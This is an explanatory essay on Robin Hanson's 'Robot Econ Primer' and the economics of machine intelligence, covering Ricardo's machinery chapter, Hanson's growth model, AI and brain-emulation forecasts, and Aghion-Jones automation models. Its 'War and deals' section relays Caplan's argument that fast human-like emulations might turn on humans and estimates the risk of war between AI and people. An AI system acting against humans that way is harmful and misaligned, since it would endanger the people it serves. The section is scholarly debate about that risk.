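# Robin Hanson's "Robot Econ Primer" and the economics of robots, wages and capital

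## Machines and wages before the post: from Ricardo to Hanson's growth model

In 2013, the economist Robin Hanson published *Robot Econ Primer*, a short post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He makes six points about an economy run by robots. Four are about how artificial intelligence might arrive, one is about how fast such an economy would grow, and one is about why the change probably would not bring a grand war or a grand deal.

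Hanson does not discuss wages in the post, but he had done so earlier, in a growth model written between 1998 and 2001. The model is part of a debate economists have had since at least 1821 about whether better and cheaper machines make a worker's labor worth more or less.

A production function is a formula that gives total output from the amounts of labor, capital and technology in use. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. In a competitive market, a worker's marginal product sets the wage, because no employer will pay a worker more than the worker adds, and rival employers bid the wage up to that point. A machine is a complement to labor if more machines raise the marginal product of a worker, and a substitute if they lower it.

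The English cotton industry had both machines that complemented workers and machines that replaced them. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe how spinning machines filled the market with cheap yarn that needed weaving, which gave handloom weavers a golden age from about 1780 to 1800. The spinning machines complemented the weavers' work, but the power loom, which spread during the 1810s, did that work itself. Real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

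### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo at first expected machinery to be good for everyone, and told the House of Commons in 1819 that it did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he retracted this view in a new chapter on machinery in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he described the replacement of human labor by machines as "often very injurious" to workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think the distress of the weavers probably contributed to his change of mind.

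Ricardo's main example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is invested in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes each year to pay workers. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. If half the men spend one year building a machine instead, the capitalist ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of food. The capital and the profit are as large as before, but once the capitalist has taken out £2,000 to live on, £5,500 remains for hiring workers, down from £13,000. From then on the business needs to produce only £7,500 of goods a year to keep up the same profit, so the capitalist is no worse off even though a large part of the workforce has lost its jobs.

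Another case in the chapter is closer to a robot economy. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food of fifty of them, fed to horses, would produce a bigger crop, so the farmer buys the horses. Total output may well rise, but the demand for labor falls because the horses do the men's work and eat the men's food.

Ricardo did not conclude that anyone should hold machinery back. He argued that inventions come gradually, that cheaper goods let owners save more and so hire more people later, and that a country that refused machines would drive its capital abroad. But in a letter of June 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he wrote that if machines could do all the work that labor does, "there would be no demand for labor." According to the editor of *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8*, Ricardo's arguments had recently converted the economist J. R. McCulloch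 to Ricardo's old position, and McCulloch had just published an article denying that any improvement in machinery could reduce wages.

McCulloch's side of the argument fared better in the nineteenth century. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Senior allowed only two exceptions to the rule that machinery cannot lower the general level of wages. Wages can fall if building the machine takes people away from producing goods for workers, or if the machine itself consumes more of those goods than it produces. These exceptions roughly match Ricardo's examples of the capitalist and the horses.

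The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, writing at the start of the twentieth century, disputed a different part of Ricardo's reasoning. He argued that workers who lose their jobs offer to work for less, which makes older, labor-intensive methods profitable again. Employers using those methods then hire the workers, and total output rises. Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, sums up the result as more output with no loss of jobs, and gains for everybody if workers also get a share of the profits. That condition matters because, in Wicksell's account, the jobs survive only through the fall in wages.

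Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, later defended even Ricardo's claim that machinery can reduce total output, partly with an example about robots. Ricardo assumed that population adjusts until wages return to bare subsistence. Under that assumption, a new machine can shrink the workforce, and total output can fall while rent and interest rise.

So the quarrel was mostly about output and jobs, since Wicksell agreed with Ricardo that a machine can lower wages. The later confidence that machines raise wages, which Acemoglu and Johnson call the "productivity bandwagon", comes more from the long rise in living standards since the Industrial Revolution than from any theorem. Better technology raises the average product of labor, or output per worker, but pay follows the marginal product, the output added by one more worker. The two move together under a Cobb-Douglas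 production function, a common textbook form in which the inputs are multiplied, but they can diverge under other functions. Although Hanson used a Cobb-Douglas function, the two diverge in his model because he changed what counts as a worker.

### Hanson's model

Hanson had already sketched the idea without mathematics in a 1994 essay, "If Uploads Come First" (abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*). In the essay, software copies of human brains multiply quickly, wages fall and total wealth rises. Hanson announced a formal model on 30 September 1998 under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The finished paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is usually cited as Hanson (2001). Hanson uses "machine intelligence" to mean machines that can do the jobs of human workers, unlike ordinary computers, which help those workers.

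The paper addresses a conflict between the record and the forecasts. Machines had so far mostly raised the demand for skilled labor, yet economists as eminent as Keynes and Leontief had predicted that machines would eventually replace most workers. Hanson's proposal is that both can be right at different times, depending on how much computers cost. The production function is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

Here Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labor, M ordinary computers, and K all other capital, including education and training. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α = .25, one percent more labor raises output by about a quarter of a percent. Because the inputs multiply, more computers make each worker more productive, so ordinary computers complement labor.

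The one unusual ingredient is the definition of labor:

L = H + U

H is human labor and U is the labor of machines that can replace it. The two add instead of multiplying, so one more machine worker has the same effect as one more human worker and lowers the marginal product of every worker, human or machine.

Whether anyone builds machine workers depends on P, the price of a computer, which falls steadily. An investor who buys one must earn the interest that the money would have earned elsewhere, and must also make up for the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper. In a competitive market, then, the yearly earnings of a machine worker have to equal

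wage = (I − growth rate of P)·P

where I is the interest rate. The growth rate of P is negative, so subtracting it adds to the cost. Hanson has computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. Take an interest rate of 5% and a machine worker priced at $100,000 (round figures for illustration, not Hanson's). The machine must bring in $5,000 of interest and about $34,700 to cover its falling value, or roughly $39,700 a year.

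As long as human workers earn less than that, nobody builds machine workers, so U is zero and the wage is αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person. Wages then rise with productivity, as usual. At the growth rates Hanson picks, they rise by about 2.8% a year.

Meanwhile the cost of hiring a machine worker keeps halving. When it falls to the level of the wage, $39,700, it becomes a ceiling on wages. If wages stood above it, investors could make a sure profit by building more machine workers until the extra labor pushed wages back down. Two years later a machine worker costs $50,000 to buy, and the ceiling is about $19,800. Wages now follow the price of computers and no longer depend on output per person. In Ricardo's letter there is no demand for labor in this situation, but in Hanson's model employers still hire people for what it costs to hire a machine.

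The 5% interest rate would probably not last. Hanson assumes that investors want a constant rate as long as growth is steady, but they may well want a higher rate when growth is faster. With logarithmic utility, the standard case Hanson mentions, the interest rate rises one for one with growth. If the rate settled at 50%, the $100,000 machine would have to earn about $84,700 a year. That would make a real difference for workers, but a little over two years of falling computer prices would offset it, and the halving would then resume.

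Output per human grows very fast throughout. Under Cobb-Douglas, wages are still proportional to average output per worker, but the workers now include machines. With Hanson's parameters, the number of workers doubles about every ten months and output only every eighteen, so output per worker falls. Hanson calls this Malthusian, and notes that wages could drop below what a human needs to live on if machines can get by on less. People who own a fixed share of the capital could still grow rich, so ownership matters a great deal.

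### Where the faster growth comes from

Write g for a yearly growth rate. In steady growth the model gives

g(Y) = [g(A) + α·g(H) − γ·g(P)] / (1 − β − γ)

The numerator adds up the outside sources of growth, which are better technology, more people and cheaper computers. The denominator reflects reinvestment. Part of any new output goes into more capital and computers, which in turn produce more output, so a small denominator magnifies the effect of the numerator.

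Hanson sets α = .25, β = .5 and γ = .02, with population growing 1.5% a year and general technology 1%. The numerator is then .01 + .00375 + .0069, the denominator is .48, and output grows 4.3% a year. Once machines can do human jobs, computers also supply labor, so labor's exponent is added to γ. This raises γ to .27 and leaves α at zero. The numerator becomes .01 + .0936, the denominator .23, and output grows 45% a year.

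Hanson also works out a case in which people go on wanting some services only from other people, perhaps for the status of having a real human serve them. Human labor then keeps an exponent of .05. Splitting each result by its source gives the following, in percentage points of growth a year:

| Source of growth | Before machine intelligence | After | After, with some human-only jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
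| General technology | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Growth of the human population | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper computers | 1.4 | 40.7 | 27.2 |
| Total | 4.3 | 45 | 31 |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |

Nearly all of the 45% growth comes from computer prices, which halve every two years and affect a much larger part of the economy than before. The end of labor scarcity explains only part of the speedup. Growth in human labor contributed just 0.8 percentage points before the change. If computer prices stopped falling but investors could still make as many machine workers as they liked, growth after the change would be only 4.3%, from general technology alone.

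The case with human-only jobs matters more for wages than for growth. If the human exponent stays at .05, the wage is again a fixed fraction of output per person, and after an initial drop it rises by about 30% a year. Ricardo made a similar point in the 1821 chapter when he wrote that workers should want the rich to spend their money on servants rather than furniture. The model can't determine whether people will keep paying for human service when a machine does it as well, because that depends on taste.

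Hanson's growth figures are sensitive to the exponents he chooses. He reports that raising all three by a fifth, and lowering technology growth to keep the starting rate about the same, cuts the later doubling time from 18 months to under six. His exponents add up to .77, so doubling every input gives less than double the output. The denominator of the later growth rate is 1 minus this sum, so larger exponents shrink it and speed up growth. If the exponents added up to 1, as textbooks often assume, the denominator would be zero and growth would accelerate instead of settling at a steady rate.

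In one variation, Hanson had technology improve with production experience instead of at a fixed pace. Moving just .009 of the exponent from humans to machines then shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving .01 eliminates steady growth. This sensitivity is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size. Hanson argued that such speeds were not absurd, citing a projection of historical trends with a median date of around 2025 for a shift to doubling times of one to two years, but that shift had not happened by December 2026.

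### Many jobs instead of one

In the simple model, computers become able to do every human job at the same moment. Hanson's next version ranks a continuous range of jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers. This advantage, a, is the number of computers it takes to match one human in a given job. Computers do all the jobs where a is below some cutoff, and humans do the rest. As computers get cheaper, the cutoff rises.

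Machines replace people within a single job, but machines and people in different jobs make each other more valuable because the contributions of those jobs multiply. Good bookkeeping, for example, makes sales work more valuable. While computers do only a few jobs, they mainly raise the value of a typical worker's work, and wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, so many people crowd into the remaining ones that wages can fall. Later models often make jobs harder to substitute for one another, with an elasticity below 1, which gives the jobs that are hardest to automate more influence.

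In this version, the human wage is what a computer earns multiplied by the human advantage at the border. If a human in the border job does the work of three computers, the human earns three times as much as a computer. With computer prices halving every two years, wages can rise only if that advantage more than doubles every two years as the border moves up. If there is any limit to the advantage, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, even if humans remain better at some jobs.

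The takeover could also be fast. Hanson supposes that the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job one quarter of the way up. Computers could then go from 25% to 75% of jobs in four years if output per person grew 22% a year. During that shift, the advantage at the border triples and the share of jobs left to humans falls by a factor of three, from 75% to 25%. In the model, the product of these two factors, nine, must equal the fall in computer prices times the rise in output per person. Over four years, prices fall by a factor of 4 and output per person rises by a factor of about 2.25. The 22% is a generous assumption, but with the earlier 2.8% a year the same shift would still take just under six years.

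Another version of the model separates hardware from software, and human labor from education, and gives much the same results. Only hardware gets cheap quickly in this version, though Hanson notes that the model could represent cheaper software by letting the human advantage shrink over time.

### What the results assume

Hanson's results depend most on the assumption that computer prices fall steadily. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, the growth formula would give 3.6% before the change and about 25% after it, and wages would halve every four years. In the main model, Hanson takes the rate of price decline as given.

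Other assumptions simplify the model. Capital never wears out, though adding wear of 10% a year would only raise the ceiling on wages in the example from $39,700 to $49,700, without changing its downward path. Machines are also built and put to work instantly. This is a more serious problem, because output is supposed to double in 18 months and factories and power stations take years to build. Hanson nevertheless calls the estimates conservative, because technology does not improve faster when the economy grows faster, and because returns diminish as all inputs grow together. These errors bias the estimates in opposite directions, and there is no obvious reason why they should cancel. The interest rate is constant along each steady path, so the model is more informative about life before and after the transition than about the transition itself.

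Hanson also concedes that the paper leaves out new kinds of jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that labor has gained from technology mainly through new tasks, which raise the marginal product of workers. By their account, these tasks became widespread in Britain only after about 1850, decades after the weavers' wages collapsed. Adding new jobs to Hanson's model would help wages if people were far better at them than machines. But if machines could learn the new jobs as cheaply as the old ones, they would take those too, and the ceiling on wages would not change.

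## The 2013 post and how its forecasts have fared

Hanson had been writing about robot economies for nearly twenty years when several economics bloggers took up the subject. He opens *Robot Econ Primer* by complaining that they wrote "as if those few bloggers were the only people ever to consider" it, then offers six points he thought newcomers often missed.

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, collected an earlier round of the debate in its *Blogs review* (2012). Paul Krugman had pointed to a shift of income from labor to profits. Larry Summers had asked an audience to imagine a machine called the Doer, which can build a house, give a massage or make a guitar flawlessly. In a world of Doers, an hour of most people's work would be worth almost nothing. Summers thought the economy was perhaps 15 or 20% of the way there.

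The post appeared by 25 June 2013, when 33rd Square's *Robin Hanson Envisions a Future Robot Society* (2013) reproduced all six points, and is probably a few weeks older. Quartz's *Robots will take our jobs, but it's hard to say when* quotes the first point to counter an article that the journalist Kevin Drum published in Mother Jones in May 2013. Drum introduced his article in Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?*, where he predicted that in two or three decades a few very rich people would own all the robots and much of the world would be permanently out of work.

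The people Hanson was answering worried mostly about wages and ownership, but he did not mention wages in any of his six points. He had argued in an earlier Overcoming Bias post, *Roberts On Robots*, that cheap robots would quickly lower pay for the tasks they do.

### Software, hardware and the survey of experts

In 2013, people commonly forecast human-level AI by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, until an affordable computer matched the human brain. Hanson's first point is that AI also needs software, and that existing hardware may be enough once somebody has that software. Quartz added that computers had long had the power of a honeybee's brain, but nobody could build a robot bee that fended for itself outside the lab. Drum had devoted at least ten paragraphs to Moore's law and one sentence to the difficulty of software before concluding that true AI was very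 likely "within a couple of decades".

Hanson's logic was sound, but Drum's crude method looks like the better guide to timing, because developing the software turned out to depend heavily on hardware. Developers train a modern language model's very large network on text rather than programming its skills by hand, so computing power replaces much of the programming that forecasters had expected people to do.

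Hanson's second point, that AI software was progressing slowly, comes from an informal survey. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he looked back in August 2012 on the field he had worked in from 1985 to 1993. He guessed that in twenty years it had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities, without speeding up. A few colleagues with equally long experience roughly agreed. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, of which 180 to 380 remained.

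By the time of the primer, Hanson had added two named experts, who said 5% for analogical reasoning and 10% for knowledge representation. The answers he collected afterwards, up to 2017, varied much more, from under 0.5% for explanations that humans can understand to 20% for natural language processing. Two researchers in constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that meets a set of conditions, such as a timetable without clashes) said computers had reached or passed human level there twenty years earlier. From 2014 on, several experts told Hanson that progress had recently sped up.

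AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same arithmetic to Hanson's answers and to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The answers Hanson collected imply a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI, and those from 2016 imply 36. Part of the gap comes from experience, since Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In the 2016 survey, answers from the eight people with that much experience imply 142 years, and answers from those with less than ten years imply 24. Newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen, or most of the progress may have been recent, in which case a twenty-year average understates the current pace.

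The time remaining depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, or a quarter of a percent a year. At a constant pace, it needs another 380 years. If the pace doubles every five years from then on (an illustrative rate), it needs about 29 years.

Events since then look much more like acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), AI models now complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional a full day, and they are improving faster than researchers can measure. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed that view two months later.

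Hanson's own view has changed less. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he still put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. Later, when GPT-3 was in the news, he gave a median date of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and said he would happily bet against its arrival in the next thirty years. This was partly because impressive AI demonstrations in 1983 had persuaded him to quit graduate school for Silicon Valley, and he had since concluded that such demonstrations appear every decade. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argued that a shrinking world population would leave room for only 60 to 90 more years' worth of innovation, and that reaching human-level AI by then would be "quite a challenge".

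He also proposed comparing what the world pays for AI with what it pays human workers, as a better test than demonstrations. He wrote that this fraction was very low and rising very slowly. It is still low, but 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that the revenue of Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, was growing at an annualized rate of 8,400%. Even if that pace was brief, the fraction is no longer rising very slowly.

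If human-level AI means machines that do nearly every job as well and as cheaply as people, Hanson's forecast that it will take centuries could still prove right, since a few difficult abilities could take a long time to develop. But the steady pace of progress he extrapolated to make that forecast has not lasted.

### Emulations

Hanson proposed getting around slow progress in software by copying the software that already exists in human brains. He describes the procedure in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*. Researchers would scan a brain finely enough to record the position and type of every part of every neuron. They would then model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run all the models together on a computer. They would not need to understand how the mind works as a whole. In the primer, Hanson thought this would likely be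 possible within a century, and so perhaps sooner than people could write AI from scratch.

The forecast of when emulation will arrive is holding up fairly well. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) describes large advances since 2008 in recording brain activity, mapping the connections between neurons and simulating the result. The cost of mapping has fallen from roughly $16,500 per neuron for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But nobody has yet recorded every signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with about 300 of them. The lack of such data limits the models more fundamentally than hardware does.

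The closest attempt so far to simulate a human brain, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, was in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, and the researchers had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. Schons thinks an optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, if work on insects and small fish succeeds first. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, also expects it to take a few decades. Even the late end of Schons's range falls before 2113, the end of Hanson's century.

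Whether emulations will arrive before other human-level AI is more doubtful. Hanson still thought this slightly more likely than not when he compared emulations with language models in the GPT-3 era. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo that draws heavily on the brain emulation report, argues the opposite, predicting artificial general intelligence within twenty years and probably within five to ten. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, far fewer than work on AI.

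The fourth point is that emulations would bring a sudden transition, because an almost finished emulation isn't of much use. The evidence so far supports the premise. A model built on the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, reproduces feeding and grooming but can't fly, court or learn, and it is useful only to neuroscientists.

But a sudden change also requires cheap hardware. The 2026 memo estimates that one human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the H100 class, a standard chip for AI. At an illustrative rent of $1 an hour per chip, an emulation that needs 20,000 chips would cost $20,000 an hour. If prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumed in his growth model, the cost will fall to about $20 an hour after twenty years. An emulation that arrived today would therefore be too expensive to employ for many years, while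 one that arrived in the late 2040s might compete with human workers at once.

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. But Hanson's economic argument depends on copying particular people who are already good at their jobs. A generic brain would first have to learn a job, and most current models leave out the changes in connections between neurons that make learning possible.

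Hanson also expected early emulations to be easier to understand and empathize with than other robots, but nobody can test that yet. The machines that have arrived instead are useful long before they can do everything a person can, so they are entering the economy task by task.

### Faster growth and the AK model

Hanson's fifth point is that growth today depends on how fast labor can grow, and that a robot economy could expand its substitute for labor much faster. He mentions the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital:

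Y = A·K

K is all capital, robots included, and A is how much output each unit of capital produces in a year. People invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of capital wears out, so capital changes each year by sAK − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − δ

Suppose people invest a quarter of output (s = .25) and 5% of capital wears out each year (δ = .05). If capital is worth three years of output, roughly the ratio in rich countries today, A is 1/3 and the economy grows 3.3% a year. If capital produces its own value in one year, A is 1, growth is 20%, and output doubles in about three and a half years.

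In an ordinary economy, growth from investment alone gradually stops, because each new machine has fewer people to run it. In the AK model it continues, because the new capital includes the workers. But the first example grows no faster than economies do now, and faster growth would require a higher A or more investment. Hanson's formal model instead has diminishing returns, and most of its fast growth comes from falling computer prices.

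The primer gives no figure for the new growth rate. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson had made a guess from the history of the world economy, which he divides into eras of roughly steady growth:

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speedup over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

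Hanson wrote that if the next era is again 60 to 250 times faster, the economy would double in a week to a month. His own figures give a slower doubling time of three weeks to three months. He later wrote of doubling "every few months or even faster", which fits those figures better. In his post on the innovation pause, he puts the average doubling time since 1980 at 24 years, which would make the range five weeks to five months.

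Hanson acknowledged that two speedups are very little to extrapolate from and that the older figures are rough, but he thought it foolish to ignore the only such transitions on record. He also gave reasons to expect a large jump in growth. Building machine workers as quickly as the economy needs them could double or quadruple the growth rate. That would cut a doubling time of 15 years to between four and eight, so the rest of the jump has to come from cheaper computing and from faster innovation as more people and machines use it.

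Hanson later added a more direct argument. A typical factory, he wrote, produces as much value in a few months as it costs to build, so factories that could also make their own workers could double the economy every few months. In the AK model, a payback time of three months means A = 4. If people still invest a quarter of output, the economy doubles about every nine months. It doubles every two months only if they invest everything. Monthly doubling at today's investment rate would require capital to pay for itself in about 11 days. The factory figure is also too optimistic for the whole economy, because capital as a whole, including buildings, roads and power lines, takes about three years to produce its own value.

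The economist Bryan Caplan objected to such speeds after Hanson expanded the emulation scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. In the discussion on Econlib (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took Caplan to be claiming that an emulation economy could not double even in a year. Yudkowsky replied that this could be true only if both molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and advanced protein biotechnology were impossible. Another commenter argued that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a connected building to live in, and that people could plausibly double the supply of those every month.

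Yudkowsky's reply rebuts the claim that fast doubling is impossible, but it doesn't show that fast doubling is likely. Hanson had written in 2008 that even radical nanotechnology would do little for growth, because it would only cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, less than a tenth of the US economy. He was describing an economy short of labor. Once machine workers are plentiful, the time it takes to build chips, power stations and factories is what mainly limits growth. The underlying disagreement between Caplan and his critics is over how much emulations could shorten that time.

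### Who would buy the output?

A commenter on the primer at Overcoming Bias raised a different problem, that "robots don't buy stuff." The commenter wrote that car factories had already replaced most of their workers, that the former workers were barely getting by as greeters at Walmart, and that companies would have no customers if robots took the remaining good jobs. Martin Ford, a software engineer and businessman, had made this argument at book length in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009).

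In Hanson's IEEE Spectrum essay, owners of real estate and of businesses that build or supply machines would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and they could spend that wealth. Emulations would also buy things, since their wages would have to cover rent on a tiny body, a little space, energy and a network connection.

In growth models, output can also go into investment, so a firm that makes robots can sell them to a firm that makes power stations. Growth is faster with fewer consumers in these models, as long as somebody invests what the consumers no longer spend. In the AK example with A = 1, raising the invested share of output from a quarter to a half raises growth from 20% to 45%.

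That condition is an assumption of the model. In a recession, people try to save more than firms want to invest, and sales and jobs fall. A quick transfer of income from workers who spend nearly all of it to owners who save much of it could cause such a slump, and a model in which all saving becomes investment can't show one. So a shortage of buyers is a serious worry about the transition, but it doesn't rule out a growing robot economy. The commenter's concern for the laid-off workers still applies either way, because an economy can have plenty of buyers even if those workers aren't among them.

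### War and deals

Hanson's last point is that the robot transition would probably bring no overall war or deal, because he thought it too big, broad and fast, though he allowed for local ones. In earlier transitions, foragers as a group never fought farmers as a group, and farmers never fought industry, although the sides in particular wars sometimes lined up that way. No one arranged a general payment to people who lived by the old methods, either.

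Two cases can't support much confidence. After two peaceful transitions out of two, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting from a short record, gives a 75% chance that the next one is peaceful and a 25% chance of a grand war. This estimate doesn't account for differences between the cases.

The shift to robots differs a good deal from the earlier shifts to farming and industry. Hanson says the shift to farming took a few millennia and the shift to industry a few centuries, but he expects this one to take years. Foragers could also take up farming, and farmers' children could work in factories, but most humans could not become robots. And the foragers' way of life nearly disappeared even without a grand war.

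In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argues, without relying on a count of transitions, that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate humans. He reasons that most differences between people never lead to war. Short people don't plot against tall people, for example, because the two groups trade with, befriend and marry each other. Wars break out between nations and ethnic groups that are largely separate.

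Caplan doubts that emulations would stay integrated. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), he argues that humans would remain in charge of AIs with robot-like minds, but that human-like emulations would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met. Emulations could live through years in a single day, and would develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations. At a thousand times human speed, a thousand emulation generations would pass in one human generation. If each emulation generation carried an independent 0.1% risk of war (an illustrative figure), the risk over one human generation would be about 63%.

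That calculation assumes the risk depends on how much time the emulations experience. Armies, factories and shortages of land or energy change at the speed of the physical world, so the true figure could be much lower. Caplan's argument still creates a problem for Hanson, who counted emulations' similarity to humans as a reason to find them predictable and sympathetic, because humans also fight wars between groups and emulations like them might too.

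Fast change strengthens Hanson's case against a grand deal in one respect, because it leaves little time to negotiate, while a war can start quickly. But his historical examples involved millions of scattered farmers and workshops with nobody to represent them, whereas a handful of companies now build the most capable AI systems. A government that wanted a deal would know which companies to negotiate with.

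## How fast an automated economy grows: the models of 2017 to 2026

The AK model that Hanson mentions in the primer assumes that machines can do all the work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017, published as a book chapter in 2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones asked how fast an economy grows while machines can do only some of it. They concluded that the tasks machines can't do may hold back the whole economy, however good machines become at the rest.

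### Zeira's model

They start from a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Production requires many tasks, whose contributions multiply as the inputs do in Hanson's formula. Workers do a task until somebody automates it, and capital does it from then on. The economy as a whole then has the production function

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where α is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. If people invest a constant fraction of output and technology A improves at a rate g, output per person grows in the long run at

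g / (1 − α)

As in Hanson's growth formula, the denominator reflects reinvestment, and it shrinks as machines take over more tasks. With g at 1%, growth is 1.5% a year if machines do a third of the tasks, 2% if they do half and 10% if they do nine tenths. The capital share equals α, so it also rises.

The twentieth century doesn't fit this, because firms kept automating while US growth and the capital share stayed roughly stable for most of the century. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, throughout the spread of electrification, the combustion engine and the computer. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that people invent new tasks for workers about as fast as they automate old ones. Aghion and his coauthors found another explanation that doesn't require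 new tasks.

### Weak links

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1 in both Zeira's model and Hanson's continuous range of jobs. Aghion and colleagues set it below 1, so extra output from one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another, and the scarcest tasks become weak links.

This produces Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. Food becomes so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on it even if they eat more.

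If machines do a fraction β of the tasks, output is

Y = A·[β^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets the elasticity, which is 1/(1 − ρ). Take ρ = −1, so that the elasticity is one half, and let machines do 90% of the tasks. With A and L both equal to 1, the formula shrinks to

Y = 1 / (.81/K + .01)

| Capital K | Output, elasticity ½ | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
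| 1,000 | 92.5 | 694 |
| Unlimited | 100 | Unlimited |

At K = 10, each automated task gets about as much capital as each human task gets labor, so no task is scarce and the elasticity makes no difference. Multiplying capital by a hundred does not increase the output of the human tasks. With an elasticity of one half, total output therefore rises only about eightfold, and the capital share falls from 89% to 7.5% because the machines' work becomes so cheap.

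More automation has the opposite effect. If machines take over nine tenths of the remaining human tasks, so that β is .99, output at K = 1,000 rises to 926, the ceiling rises to 10,000 and the capital share returns to 91%. Aghion and colleagues show that the effects of adding machines and automating tasks can balance. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth settles at a steady rate and the capital share in their simulation levels off at about a third, even though the share of tasks left to people approaches zero. In the example, the ceiling is 1/(1 − β)², so automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year raises it by about 2% a year.

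This shows that a long period of automation can leave growth and the capital share stable, but it doesn't explain why they were stable. The steady path requires that machines such as tractors and computers never improve. If they do, the two forces balance only by coincidence, and Aghion and colleagues concede that economists don't know enough about how automation proceeds to predict which will be stronger.

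The elasticity matters for Hanson's forecast only if machines take over gradually. In his version with many jobs, growth would already speed up a lot once computers did 90% of the work, as in the right-hand column of the table. But with an elasticity of one half, most of the gain comes when machines take over the last few percent of tasks.

### Three ways for growth to explode

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date, so something outside the model must stop the growth before then.

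Full automation of goods production gives a Type I explosion. The economy becomes an AK economy whose A keeps rising, and it grows at

g + sA − δ

with s the invested share of output and δ the rate at which capital wears out. Take the ordinary values from before (s = .25, δ = .05, A = 1/3) and let technology improve 2% a year. Growth starts at 5.3%, reaches about 14% after 35 years, when A has doubled, and 30% after 70 years. "Explosion" is a strong word for something that takes a lifetime, though a higher starting A would shorten it a great deal.

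Full automation of research can give a Type II explosion. In a simplified version of the model, technology grows at the rate c·A^φ, where A is the level of technology and φ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. Suppose A starts at 1, c is 2% a year and φ is ½. Technology quadruples in 50 years, again in the next 25, again in the next 12½, and becomes infinite after 100 years. If φ is zero, growth stays at 2%. If φ is negative, growth slows down because research effort doesn't grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Many economists think φ is negative. AI might be a much better researcher than people are, but Aghion and colleagues write that it would not change which ideas there are to find.

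With an elasticity of 1, partial automation can be enough for a Type II explosion. If machines do a share α of goods tasks and b of research tasks, the condition is

b > (1 − α)·(1 − φ)

With φ = ½, automating half of each is more than enough. With φ = −2, a value Charles Jones used in later work, machines would have to do more than three quarters of each. The economist Phil Trammell found an error in the published proof of this result and supplied a correct proof, and Jones has since linked to another by ChatGPT. If the elasticity is below 1, partial automation is never enough, because human labor eventually becomes the scarce input.

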